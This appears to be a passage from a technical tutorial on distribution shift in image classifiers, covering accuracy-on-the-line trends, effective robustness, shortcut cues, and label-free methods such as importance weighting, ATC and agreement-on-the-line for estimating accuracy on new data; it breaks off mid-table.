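The shift moves the centre from μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and changes the standard deviation from σ to γσ. Putting these values into the formula gives

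probit of OOD accuracy = (α/γ) × probit of ID accuracy + (β/(γσ)) × cos(θ, Δ).

The last factor is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the random direction. When the number of dimensions d is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, and the cosine is typically about 1/√d. With 100,000 dimensions it is about 0.003. The last term therefore nearly vanishes, and all linear classifiers fall close to one line with slope α/γ. The simulation used α = 0.7 and γ = 1, so a classifier with 90% ID accuracy should have about 82% OOD accuracy. Nearest-neighbour and random-features classifiers followed the same line, although the theorem covers only linear ones.

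The line in this theorem has no intercept, so it doesn't reproduce the slope of about 1 and intercept of about −0.45 measured on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set. CIFAR-10 also has ten classes, while the theorem has two. The model shows how a line can arise, but it doesn't reproduce the lines that researchers measured.

The derivation is more useful for showing what breaks the trend. It assumes that Δ is unrelated to the weights. If a shift moves the class centres against a direction that classifiers learned to use, the cosine between Δ and the weights is negative, and it is most negative for the classifiers that use that direction most. This happens, for example, when a background that went with one class in training goes with the other class in use. Conversely, a model pretrained on other data may already contain information about Δ, and it can then lie above the line.

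The trend can also break when a shift changes how the data's variation is spread across directions. Miller and colleagues tested this on the noisy CIFAR-10 images, where the noise is equally strong in all directions but the images vary more in some directions than in others. When they instead added noise with the same pattern of variation as the images, the trend's R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

### Effective robustness

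If OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy, a new training method can raise OOD accuracy just by producing a better model overall. To tell whether the method helps specifically with distribution shift, researchers have to account for the OOD gain expected from higher ID accuracy.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, illustrate the problem with two models. The first scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one. The second scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly more accurate under the shift, but it lost 14 points and the first lost only 5. They define effective robustness as

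effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy),

where β(x) is the OOD accuracy that the trend predicts for a model with ID accuracy x. They fitted the trend to models trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way. If the trend were the line with slope 1 and intercept −0.5, the prediction would be 63% for the first model and 78% for the second. Their effective robustness would be about +12 and −2 points.

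High effective robustness doesn't make a model useful. Suppose someone takes a ten-class model with 90% ID and 78% OOD accuracy and replaces half of its answers with random guesses. Its accuracies fall to 50% and 44%. The line predicts 31% OOD accuracy for a model with 50% ID accuracy, so the model's effective robustness is now +13 points, although it is less accurate both ID and OOD. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that a method causes in the same model. A useful method has to improve both effective and relative robustness.

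Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. Most conditions were artificial changes to the images, such as blur, noise or adversarial attacks, and seven were natural shifts with unmodified images. The models included 86 that used a technique meant to increase robustness and 30 that had trained on much more data than ImageNet contains.

Ordinary models followed the trend closely on natural shifts from separately collected images, with an R² of 1.00 on ImageNetV2, 0.95 on ObjectNet, and 0.95 and 0.83 on two sets of video frames. The robustness techniques gave little or no benefit on these four test sets, even when they worked well against artificial changes. Among models not trained in the ordinary way, effective robustness to artificial corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05.

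Other tests of natural shift check whether a model gives the same answer on nearly identical video frames. On one of them, models trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But ResNet-50s trained this way were 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than ordinary ResNet-50s, so their relative robustness was negative.

Training on larger and more diverse data was the only method that raised effective robustness on several natural shifts, and the gains were small and uneven. The highest effective robustness on the separately collected test sets was about 1 to 2 points. A network trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points, while one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had an effective robustness of −0.2. In the best case on ImageNetV2, extra data reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.6 points to 7.5.

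Training set size alone doesn't seem to be the cause. Taori and colleagues trained networks on subsets of ImageNet containing from half to one thirty-second of the images, and separately on fewer classes. Accuracy changed but effective robustness did not. All these training sets were smaller than ImageNet, so the experiment can't rule out an effect of size in much larger collections.

### CLIP and the role of the training data

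CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their captions, brought much larger gains. A typical ImageNet model loses about 12 points on ImageNetV2, while CLIP loses about 6. Because CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes: the number of images, the mix of images, the use of captions in training, the wording of class names at test time, and the training loss.

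To isolate the effect of captions, "Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" (Fang et al., 2022) recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. It compared models trained on these images with the recovered text to models trained on the same images with class labels. When accuracy on shifted test sets was plotted against ImageNet accuracy, both groups followed roughly the same line, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness. The comparison with CLIP is indirect, because the best model trained on the recovered text reached only 31.5% on ImageNet, far below CLIP.

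A second experiment used about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs from the YFCC collection. A CLIP-style model trained on these images and captions scored 37.9% on ImageNet and 19.9% on average across the shifted test sets. For comparison, Fang and colleagues trained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million photographs whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. This model scored 35.7% and 18.8%, and its effective robustness was similar. Both models were more robust than those trained on ImageNet.

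Rewording the class names sometimes raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, as mixing in random guesses would. Networks trained on ImageNet with losses similar to CLIP's gained almost no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues conclude that the mix of training images accounts for nearly all of CLIP's robustness. Captions help indirectly by letting developers assemble a diverse collection without labelling it by hand.

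A diverse training set may help by teaching a model features that carry over to new kinds of images, or because it already contains images of those kinds. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, separated these possibilities for renditions, such as drawings, paintings and clip art. Researchers have long used renditions as OOD tests for models trained on photographs.

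They hand-labelled 19,000 random images from LAION, a public web collection similar to CLIP's training data, and used some of them to train a classifier that tells photographs from renditions. At its strictest setting, the classifier identified at least 7.9% of the roughly 200 million LAION images, or about 16 million, as renditions, compared with 0.4% in ImageNet. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on training sets of about 57 million images each.

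| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions was less than half as high, averaged over several test sets from which the researchers had removed images of the wrong kind. The ratio stayed about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. On shifted photographs, such as those in ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, models trained only on photographs were as robust as the others. So most of CLIP's accuracy on drawings depends on having drawings in its training data, but its gains on photographs don't.

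### Why "in-distribution" is unclear for web-trained models

The horizontal axis of a trend plot is supposed to show accuracy on the training distribution. The ImageNet test set measures this for a model trained on ImageNet, but not for CLIP, whose training data has a different distribution. Nobody outside OpenAI can draw a test set from CLIP's training distribution, because the dataset is private. A test set of sketches may be closer to part of that data than researchers assume.

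Miller and colleagues use "in-distribution" for the dataset of the task at hand, even when a model was pretrained on other data. They also tested networks trained on ImageNet, with no training on CIFAR-10, on both CIFAR-10 and its rebuilt version, so neither test set came from the networks' training distribution. These networks were less accurate on the rebuilt images than on the originals, but the drop was smaller than for networks trained on CIFAR-10. This suggests that the usual drop comes partly from harder images and partly from learning patterns specific to CIFAR-10.

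Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or the satellite images followed the same lines as networks without pretraining, but those fine-tuned on the wildlife photographs followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suspect that ImageNet's varied camera angles helped with new wildlife cameras, and that pretraining had less to add for satellite images because they are all taken from directly overhead.

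For web-trained models, effective robustness therefore depends on which models define the baseline. A positive value relative to ImageNet models shows that the new training data were better for that shift, but not that the model can handle kinds of images it has never encountered. The trend also predicts poorly when the models being compared were trained on different datasets, as with the recent vision encoders whose scores differed far more on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

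### Inverse correlations in real data

The shape and background example, with ID accuracies of 80% for the shape and 95% for the background, shows how higher ID accuracy can go with lower OOD accuracy. Let r be the background's accuracy elsewhere. Suppose a family of models follows the background on a fraction w of photographs, chosen at random, and the shape on the rest. Then

ID accuracy = 80 + 15w and OOD accuracy = 80 + (100r − 80)w,

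both in percent. With r = 10%, each extra point of ID accuracy costs 4.7 points of OOD accuracy. With r = 85%, each extra point brings a third of a point OOD, although these models use the same background cue to the same extent. The trend reverses only when the cue becomes less reliable than the alternative.

Earlier large studies had not reported such reversals. Teney, Oh and colleagues looked for them on Camelyon17 in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022). They took ten networks pretrained with different random seeds, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer with ten seeds for one to ten epochs (passes through the training data), which gave 1,000 models. They also trained 24,000 models with an extra penalty that pushes copies of the last layer to rely on different features.

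For nearly every pretrained network, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose with longer training. The ordinary models covered only a narrow range of ID accuracy, and the pattern was sometimes visible only under magnification, but it was obvious in the models with the diversity penalty. In some cases OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell, which suggests that training helped up to a point, after which the networks fitted details of the original hospitals.

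Teney and colleagues then showed how a study could miss this trade-off. They kept only the ordinary models trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten pretrained networks together. The downward trends disappeared, leaving a nearly vertical band of models with similar ID accuracy and very different OOD accuracy. A study that trains every model to its best ID score would find only this band, because it discards any model with slightly lower ID accuracy but better OOD accuracy.

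They also trained standard networks, without the diversity penalty, on five other datasets and found inverse correlations between ID and OOD accuracy on four, to different extents. On Waterbirds and on a dataset of scientific papers from different years, the epoch with the best ID accuracy often didn't have the best OOD accuracy, so stopping training at the best ID score would often have missed the model that did best OOD.

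This evidence shows that reversals happen in real data, but not how common they are, which Teney and colleagues say is hard to estimate. The clearest pattern on Camelyon17 comes from models whose last layers were retrained with a penalty that developers rarely use, and Waterbirds is an artificial dataset. Teney and colleagues propose that small shifts give a rising line, larger ones give scattered or falling patterns, and extreme ones leave every model inaccurate, though they call this ordering informal. The size of a shift probably matters less than whether it affects a cue that the models use.

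### Wrong labels that reverse the trend

Errors in the training labels can also reverse the trend. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trace this effect to the combination of a model memorising wrong labels and data containing many nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task.

To fit a wrongly labelled example exactly, a model has to use something that distinguishes it from correctly labelled ones, and it can use nuisance features for this. Each may get only a tiny weight, with little effect on ID accuracy. Suppose a linear classifier puts a weight of 0.01 on each of 1,000 nuisance features, and the shift moves each feature by 1 in the unfavourable direction. The total score changes by 10, overturning every answer whose score was below 10. Sanyal and colleagues prove more generally that a linear classifier's guaranteed minimum OOD error grows with the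 number of nuisance features it uses, provided the shift points against their weights and the classifier's scores are not too large.

In their first experiment, they divided handwritten digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and gave each image a colour correlated with its class. They trained networks until the networks fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. The OOD test used correct labels and a weaker link between colour and class. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose.

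The second experiment used satellite images in which the region of the world was correlated with the correct label. The researchers trained more than 400 networks and, in one condition, corrupted each label with 50% probability. Among networks that fitted all the noisy labels, ordinary test accuracy was negatively correlated with accuracy elsewhere. The correlation was positive for networks trained on clean labels, and positive but weaker for networks whose training stopped early or that were too small or too constrained to memorise the noise.

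In the simulations, extra training examples raised ID accuracy but also increased the number of wrong labels to memorise, and OOD accuracy fell. A corruption rate of 50% is far above the error rate of most curated datasets, so ID and OOD accuracy may rarely move in opposite directions at ordinary noise levels. The experiments still give developers a reason to check whether a network has fitted every training label and how many of those labels are wrong.

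### Benchmarks that leave shortcuts useful

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that shortcuts can do harm even though accuracy on the line is common. Domain generalization benchmarks test models on sources of data missing from training, and they are supposed to show whether models avoid misleading cues. The researchers derive conditions under which a shift reveals that a model depends on such cues, and they prove that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. A benchmark with a strong positive trend therefore can't be testing for shortcuts. They call such benchmarks misspecified, and their audit found that most leading benchmarks are.

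*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper, describes one such condition in words: cues that don't cause the label must reverse or become much weaker outside the training distribution. In the shape and background example, r has to fall below 80%. If the background is still right 85% of the time in the benchmark's OOD data, models that follow it will score higher there too.

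*Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a benchmark with deliberately misleading backgrounds, makes a similar point about the satellite images. The OOD test images come from later years, but this shift doesn't reverse the correlations in the training data. The R² of 0.984 on that dataset is therefore good evidence that test accuracy predicts accuracy on photographs from later years, but weak evidence that it does so when a useful cue becomes misleading.

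Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports the researchers' advice to prefer benchmarks without the trend, with chest drains in pneumothorax X-rays as its example. The advice suits researchers who compare methods for avoiding shortcuts. But a developer forecasting next year's accuracy on satellite images has no reason to discard a dataset because its trend is regular.

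A benchmark without a trend is also not necessarily a good test of shortcuts. The mathematical result shows that harmful shifts lead to a missing trend, but other things can weaken a trend too. On Camelyon17, for example, the small number of slides probably adds to the scatter. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for events that change the data naturally, such as a pandemic, because researchers can then name the cue that changed.

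### OODSelect: subsets where better models do worse

Accuracy on a whole OOD test set can rise with ordinary test accuracy even when accuracy on part of that set falls. Suppose one model is right on 60% of a group of patients that makes up 77% of the OOD test set, and on 40% of the rest. A second model, with higher ordinary test accuracy, is right on 57% of that group and 80% of the rest. The second model is more accurate overall, 62% to 55%, but less accurate on the larger group.

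Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed OODSelect to find such groups. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which OOD items each model got right. For a chosen subset size, OODSelect looks for the subset with the lowest correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the subset. Because there are far too many subsets to try them all, it gives each item a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually, with a penalty that keeps their total near the chosen size. They searched with one set of models and measured the final correlation on others.

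The table shows the largest subset for each dataset on which the correlation was about −0.3 or lower.

| OOD test set | Items | Largest such subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from an unseen hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour patches, one unseen hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Everyday photographs from a different collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
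| Tumour patches, another unseen hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife photographs from a new location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches, for models trained on other styles | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on the full test set and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000. The sketches were the weakest case, with a correlation already about zero at 60% of the test set. Whether such subsets exist and how large they are therefore depends heavily on the dataset.

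Random subsets of the same sizes kept the strong positive correlation. The result also held with rank correlations, which are less sensitive to outlying models, and when the search and the final measurement used different types of network, although the negative correlations became weaker. The X-ray subset differed from the full test set in its mix of patients by sex and race and in the proportion with support devices. In the wildlife data, examples from the subset included half-hidden animals and infrared pictures, while the excluded images included centred animals in daylight.

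These checks don't establish why the correlation turns negative. Wrong test labels can also cause it, because a better model gives the true answer more often and is marked wrong each time. Salaudeen and colleagues find that the items most often misclassified have a correlation near zero, which they take as evidence that OODSelect isn't just finding difficult or mislabelled items. But if nearly every model gets an item wrong, accuracy on it barely varies between models, so no strong correlation could appear. Mislabelled items could still be selected if weak models often guess the wrong label that the test counts as correct. Label errors are unlikely to explain a subset of 77%, but they could contribute.

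A negative correlation also doesn't measure the size of the accuracy gap. It would be just as strong if the best models did one point worse on the subset as if they did twenty points worse. And because the method chooses items by looking at results, a selected subset may not match any group that a hospital would naturally encounter. In a more direct comparison, MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at the second.

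For vision-language models tested without any training on these datasets, the correlations on the selected subsets were positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. This doesn't show that the models avoid shortcuts, because both test sets may be outside their training distribution. Both may also have been in their training data, since many of these datasets are public.

### When choosing by ID accuracy is safe

Miller and colleagues' advice on model selection depends on the trend holding for the shifts that matter. If it does, the best model on the ID test set is also the best under those shifts. The evidence above suggests when a developer can expect the trend to hold.

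The candidate models should have the same kind of training data. Models with different sizes, architectures and training times usually fall on one line, but pretraining on different datasets can put them on separate lines.

The expected shift should also resemble one for which someone has measured the trend. Linear trends often hold for a family of related shifts. CIFAR-10 models, for example, follow one on two rebuilt test sets and on two other image collections. A trend measured on last year's satellite images is therefore reasonable evidence for next year's, but no evidence for images from a new sensor that removes a cue the models use.

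Choosing a model by ID accuracy is unsafe when the training data contain a cue that will disappear or reverse when the model is used, such as chest drains, hospital markers or a doctor's ink. It is also unsafe when models have memorised many wrong labels, or when the developer needs good results for every group of users instead of a good average. In medical imaging, several of these problems often occur together.

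Even a reliable trend can't determine which of two models with similar ID accuracy is better OOD. Suppose the line has slope 1 and intercept −0.5, and the candidate models' OOD accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the probit scale, with about two thirds of them between 61% and 90%. The scatter around the line has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √(1 − R²). If the scatter is normal, the chance that the model with the higher ID accuracy is also better OOD is as follows.

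| R², and a shift with this value | 91% against 90% ID | 95% against 90% ID |
|---|---|---|
| 0.996 (ImageNetV2) | 91% | over 99% |
| 0.984 (satellite images) | 75% | over 99% |
| 0.881 (wildlife cameras, pretrained) | 60% | 93% |

Some of the scatter is sampling noise in the OOD scores, so the true chances are slightly higher. Still, on data like the wildlife photographs, a one-point lead in ID accuracy is only a little better than a coin toss at predicting which model will do better OOD. A developer choosing between such close models should keep several candidates and compare them on data from the new setting.

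A developer can use ID accuracy to choose the best model as long as the line rises, but forecasting that model's OOD accuracy also requires the slope and intercept, which differ between shifts. A model with 90% ID accuracy would have 78% OOD accuracy on the line used here, but 86% if the intercept were −0.2. To find the line, the developer needs labelled OOD items and several models with clearly different ID accuracies.

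## Estimating accuracy on new data without labels

Developers often have plenty of inputs from a new setting but no labels for them. A hospital that buys a tumour detector can run it on thousands of its own slides in a day, but its pathologists would need much longer to label them. The developer has a fixed model, a labelled test set from the old distribution P and unlabelled inputs from the new distribution Q, and wants to know the model's accuracy on Q. Any estimate depends on an assumption about how P and Q are related. The best methods come within one or two percentage points of the true accuracy when the assumption is roughly right, but the error can exceed 20 points when it is wrong.

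### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, the model's accuracy on each kind of input stays the same. Let a(x) be the probability that the model is right on input x. Its accuracy on Q is the average of a(x) over the new inputs:

accuracy on Q = Σ q(x) · a(x) = Σ p(x) · [q(x) / p(x)] · a(x).

The last expression is an average over the old distribution, with each input weighted by w(x) = q(x) / p(x). The developer can therefore use importance weighting, which estimates it from the old test items as (w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ) / n, where cᵢ is 1 if the model is right on item i and 0 if it is wrong.

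Suppose a model is right on 95% of daytime photographs and 70% of night-time ones, and the test set has 900 daytime and 100 night-time photographs. The model gets 855 + 70 = 925 right, so its test accuracy is 92.5%. In use, half the photographs are daytime and half are night-time. Each group's weight is its share of photographs in use divided by its share of the test set, which is 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56 for day and 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 for night. The weighted total is 855 × 0.5 / 0.9 + 70 × 5 = 825 out of 1,000, so the estimated accuracy in use is 82.5%.

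The estimate is much less precise than the original score because it depends mainly on 100 photographs. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size, which for weighted items is

(w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²).

The effective sample size here is 1,000² / (900 × 0.56² + 100 × 5²), or about 360. A fresh sample of 360 labelled photographs from the new setting would give a 95% interval of about 3.9 points either way. The weighted estimate has a slightly wider interval, about 4.5 points either way, because the model's results vary most on the night-time photographs, which have the largest weights. The interval for the original score was 1.6 points either way.

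If there are only two kinds of photograph, the developer can find the weights by counting. For more complicated inputs, developers commonly train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the two sets are the same size and the classifier gives an input probability s of being new, the input's weight is s / (1 − s). For example, if 100 of 1,000 old photographs and 500 of 1,000 new ones were taken at night, s for a night photograph is 500/600, or 5/6, and its weight is 5.

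Adding input features can never increase the effective sample size, as Maia Polo and Vicente (2020) prove in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*. If three independent features each shifted as much as the time of day did, the effective sample would be 0.36³ of the total, or 47 items out of 1,000. With five such features, it would be six. Maia Polo and Vicente recommend reducing the number of features before weighting. When estimating accuracy, the developer can safely drop a feature only if its distribution has not changed or the model's accuracy doesn't depend on it.

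Another remedy is to raise every weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0 leaves the old score unchanged, and a power of 1 applies the full correction. In the example, a power of 0.5 raises the effective sample from 360 to 800, but the estimate becomes 88.75%, more than six points too high. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), which is about training models with such weights, notes that the best power depends on things the developer doesn't know, including how severe the shift is. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) keeps the weights as even as possible while matching selected statistics of the new data, and reports estimates of the error on that data that are 30% to 70% better than earlier methods'.

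The developer also has to decide which population the estimate should describe. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the unlabelled cases from the labelled and unlabelled cases combined. If the photograph example had 1,000 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled cases, accuracy would be 82.5% on the unlabelled cases and 87.5% on all 2,000.

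### Inputs that the old test set never contained

Importance weighting requires that every input that can occur in the new setting could also have occurred in the old one. For an input that couldn't, p(x) is zero, so the weight q(x) / p(x) is undefined, and the old test set contains no such input.

Suppose 10% of the photographs in use come from a thermal camera that the test set never included, and the rest are split evenly between day and night. The weights for day and night become 0.5 and 4.5, and the weighted total is 742.5 out of 1,000. The model could be right on none of the thermal photographs or all of them, so its accuracy is between 74.25% and 84.25%.

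The average weight can reveal the gap. It should be 1 over the old items, but here it is 0.9 because the old test set covers only 90% of the new photographs. Software commonly rescales the weights to average 1, which hides the gap and gives an estimate of 82.5%. A developer should therefore check the average before rescaling, and look at any new inputs that the second classifier identifies as new with near certainty.

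### Recovering the class mix under label shift

Under label shift, the model's accuracy within each class stays the same, so the developer needs only the new class frequencies to estimate accuracy on the new data. The developer can work these out from how often the model gives each answer.

The screening model from the section on uneven test sets detects 60% of sick people and gives false alarms for 5% of healthy ones. If a share π of people are sick, the share of positive predictions is

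0.60π + 0.05(1 − π) = 0.05 + 0.55π.

If the model flags 27% of people at a new clinic, the prevalence π is (0.27 − 0.05) / 0.55, or 40%. At that prevalence, the model's accuracy is 81%. Using 27% as the prevalence would undercount the sick people by almost a third.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) extend this calculation to any number of classes in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. They arrange the model's answer rates for each true class in a table, the confusion matrix, and solve one linear equation per class. The method needs three conditions:

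- Each class must look the same in the old and new data.
- Every class in the new data must also occur in the old data.
- The confusion matrix must be invertible, which fails if, for example, the model answers in the same way for two different classes.

The estimator works even if the model is inaccurate or biased, as long as these conditions hold. Epidemiologists used an earlier version of it in the 1960s, but Lipton and colleagues learned this only after submitting their paper.

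An inaccurate model makes the estimate noisier. In the screening example, dividing by 0.55 turns a one-percentage-point error in the positive rate into a 1.8-point error in the prevalence estimate. For a model with 20% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate, the divisor is 0.10, and the same error becomes 10 points. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) warns that small errors in the confusion matrix can grow in the same way.

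Sensitivity is often the least precise input to the calculation. If the old test set has 1,000 people and 5% are sick, the 60% sensitivity is estimated from only 50 people. With 1,000 unlabelled people from the new clinic, the 95% intervals are then about ±11 percentage points for prevalence and ±9 for accuracy. If the old test set had 500 sick and 500 healthy people instead, the accuracy interval would be about ±3 points.

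The formula also gives an answer under other kinds of shift, but that answer can be wrong. Suppose the new clinic has the old prevalence of 5%, but its scanner raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 25%. The model again flags 27% of people, so the formula again gives 40% prevalence and 81% accuracy. The true accuracy is 74%. In this example, we can tell from the positive rate that something else has changed only if the rate is below 5% or above 60%, because no prevalence could produce such a rate.

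### Average thresholded confidence

Importance weighting and the label-shift formula each assume a specific kind of shift. Other methods use the model's confidence, without specifying what has changed. The simplest estimates accuracy as the model's average confidence on the new inputs. This works only if the model is calibrated on those inputs, meaning its answers are right as often as its confidence implies. Networks often become overconfident on shifted data, so the estimate tends to be too high.

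Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, introduced average thresholded confidence (ATC), which needs less from the confidence scores:

1. Give each labelled old item a score based on the model's output, such as its highest class probability.
2. Choose a threshold so that the share of old items below it equals the model's error rate on the old items.
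3. Take the share of new items below the same threshold as the estimated error rate.

Suppose the model is wrong on 10% of the old items. The threshold is then set so that 10% of old items score below it. If 27% of new items score below it, the estimated accuracy is 73%.

The model can be right on some items below the threshold and wrong on some above it. Of 1,000 old items, the model gets 100 wrong and 100 are below the threshold, but the overlap may be only 60 items. The 40 right answers below the threshold then offset the 40 wrong answers above it. ATC is accurate on the new data if these two groups are still the same size. Suppose the model gets 190 of the 270 low-scoring new items wrong and 80 right. If it also gets 80 high-scoring items wrong, the estimate of 73% is exact. If it gets 200 of them wrong, the true accuracy is 61%.

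Garg and colleagues compared ATC with several other methods. The table shows the average absolute error of each method's estimates, in percentage points, after they adjusted the models' confidence to fit the old data. Their version of importance weighting uses weights based only on the model's confidence. The disagreement method trains a second copy of the model with a different random seed and estimates the error rate as the share of new items on which the two copies give different predictions.

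| Shift | Average confidence | Importance weighting | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rebuilt test set | 6.9 | 5.7 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, artificial corruptions | 8.5 | 10.1 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Online comments | 11.0 | 10.8 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| Living things, same subtypes | 10.5 | 11.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
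| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 27.0 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 31.5 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC has the lowest error in every row, often by a factor of two or more, but the last two rows show a serious limitation. In these tests, each class keeps its name but contains subtypes missing from the training data, as if a model had learned "dog" from some breeds and was then tested on others. An error of 18 points is too large for most decisions about whether to deploy a model.

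Garg and colleagues also analysed a simplified problem with a shape cue that always determines the label and a background cue that is only correlated with the label. They prove that ATC's estimate converges to the true accuracy when only the reliability of the background cue changes, because the scores within each combination of shape and background keep the same distribution. ATC can overestimate accuracy when the shape cue covers a narrower range in the new data.

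Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a similar difficulty in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*. Radar echoes change with the surroundings, and a threshold set on old echoes is reliable only if the relation between scores and mistakes stays the same. They instead measure how far the detector's output probabilities on new echoes are from the class mix in the training data, and their method outperformed the others they tested on measured radar data. But because the training mix is the reference, the change could look like a loss of accuracy if targets become more common.

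### Agreement between pairs of models

Even when accuracy on the line holds, predicting OOD accuracy requires the line's slope and intercept. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) shows how to estimate them without labelled OOD examples.

The agreement of two models is the share of items on which they give the same answer, so it can be measured without labels. Baek and colleagues calculated it on ID and OOD data for many pairs of neural networks and plotted the results on the probit scale. Whenever OOD accuracy was close to a linear function of ID accuracy, OOD agreement was also close to a linear function of ID agreement, with nearly the same slope and intercept. When accuracy didn't follow a line, agreement didn't either.

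A developer can therefore fit the agreement line and apply it to a model's ID accuracy to estimate its OOD accuracy. On ImageNetV2, the agreement line has slope 0.972 and intercept −0.274. A model with 80% ID accuracy has a probit of 0.84, so its predicted OOD probit is 0.972 × 0.84 − 0.274, or 0.54, which corresponds to an accuracy of 70.7%. The accuracy line, which requires OOD labels, has slope 0.946 and intercept −0.309 and gives 68.7%, so the estimate from the agreement line is two points too high.

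A refined version, ALine-D, also uses each model's own OOD agreement with the others. Two models often agree more often than they are right, because they share some mistakes. Suppose they have ID accuracies of 90% and 92%, and agree on 94% of ID items and 85% of OOD items. On the probit scale, their average ID accuracy is 0.21 below their ID agreement. With a slope of 0.95, the method subtracts 0.95 × 0.21 = 0.20 from the OOD agreement of 1.04, which gives an average OOD accuracy of about 80%. Each pair provides one equation, and with at least three models the developer can solve for each model's accuracy.

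The table gives average absolute errors in percentage points. Simple agreement estimates accuracy as the share of OOD items on which two models agree.

| OOD test data | R² of the agreement line | ALine-D | ATC | Simple agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
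| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |
| Tumour patches, unseen hospital | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |

ALine-D and ATC are about equally good in the first four rows. The main advantage of agreement is that developers can tell from a low R² that an estimate may be wrong before anyone uses it, as with the wildlife and tumour data. ALine-D still does better than ATC on those two datasets, but average confidence does slightly better than either method on the wildlife data, with an error of 4.5 points.

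The two lines match only for neural networks, not for older types of model such as random forests. The method also needs several networks, but snapshots of one network taken during training can be used instead. With snapshots, the accuracy estimates were off by an average of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2.

More seriously, models can share mistakes. Zang and colleagues point out that two detectors with the same training data and design may make the same errors under a shift, and disagreement can't reveal those errors. In the extreme case, every network relies on the background cue from the shortcut example, so agreement stays at 100% after the shift while accuracy falls from 95% to 10%. Baek and colleagues found that agreement and accuracy usually move together on the benchmarks they tested, but no theorem guarantees this for a new shift.

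### Why no method works for every shift

The flu clinic from the first section shows how the same unlabelled data can be consistent with two different accuracies. In summer, 5% of its patients have influenza and 13.5% have a fever. A model predicts "influenza" for every patient with a fever and "not influenza" for everyone else. In the new data, 31% of patients have a fever, and nobody has recorded the diagnoses.

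| In the new data | If the shift is label shift | If the shift is covariate shift |
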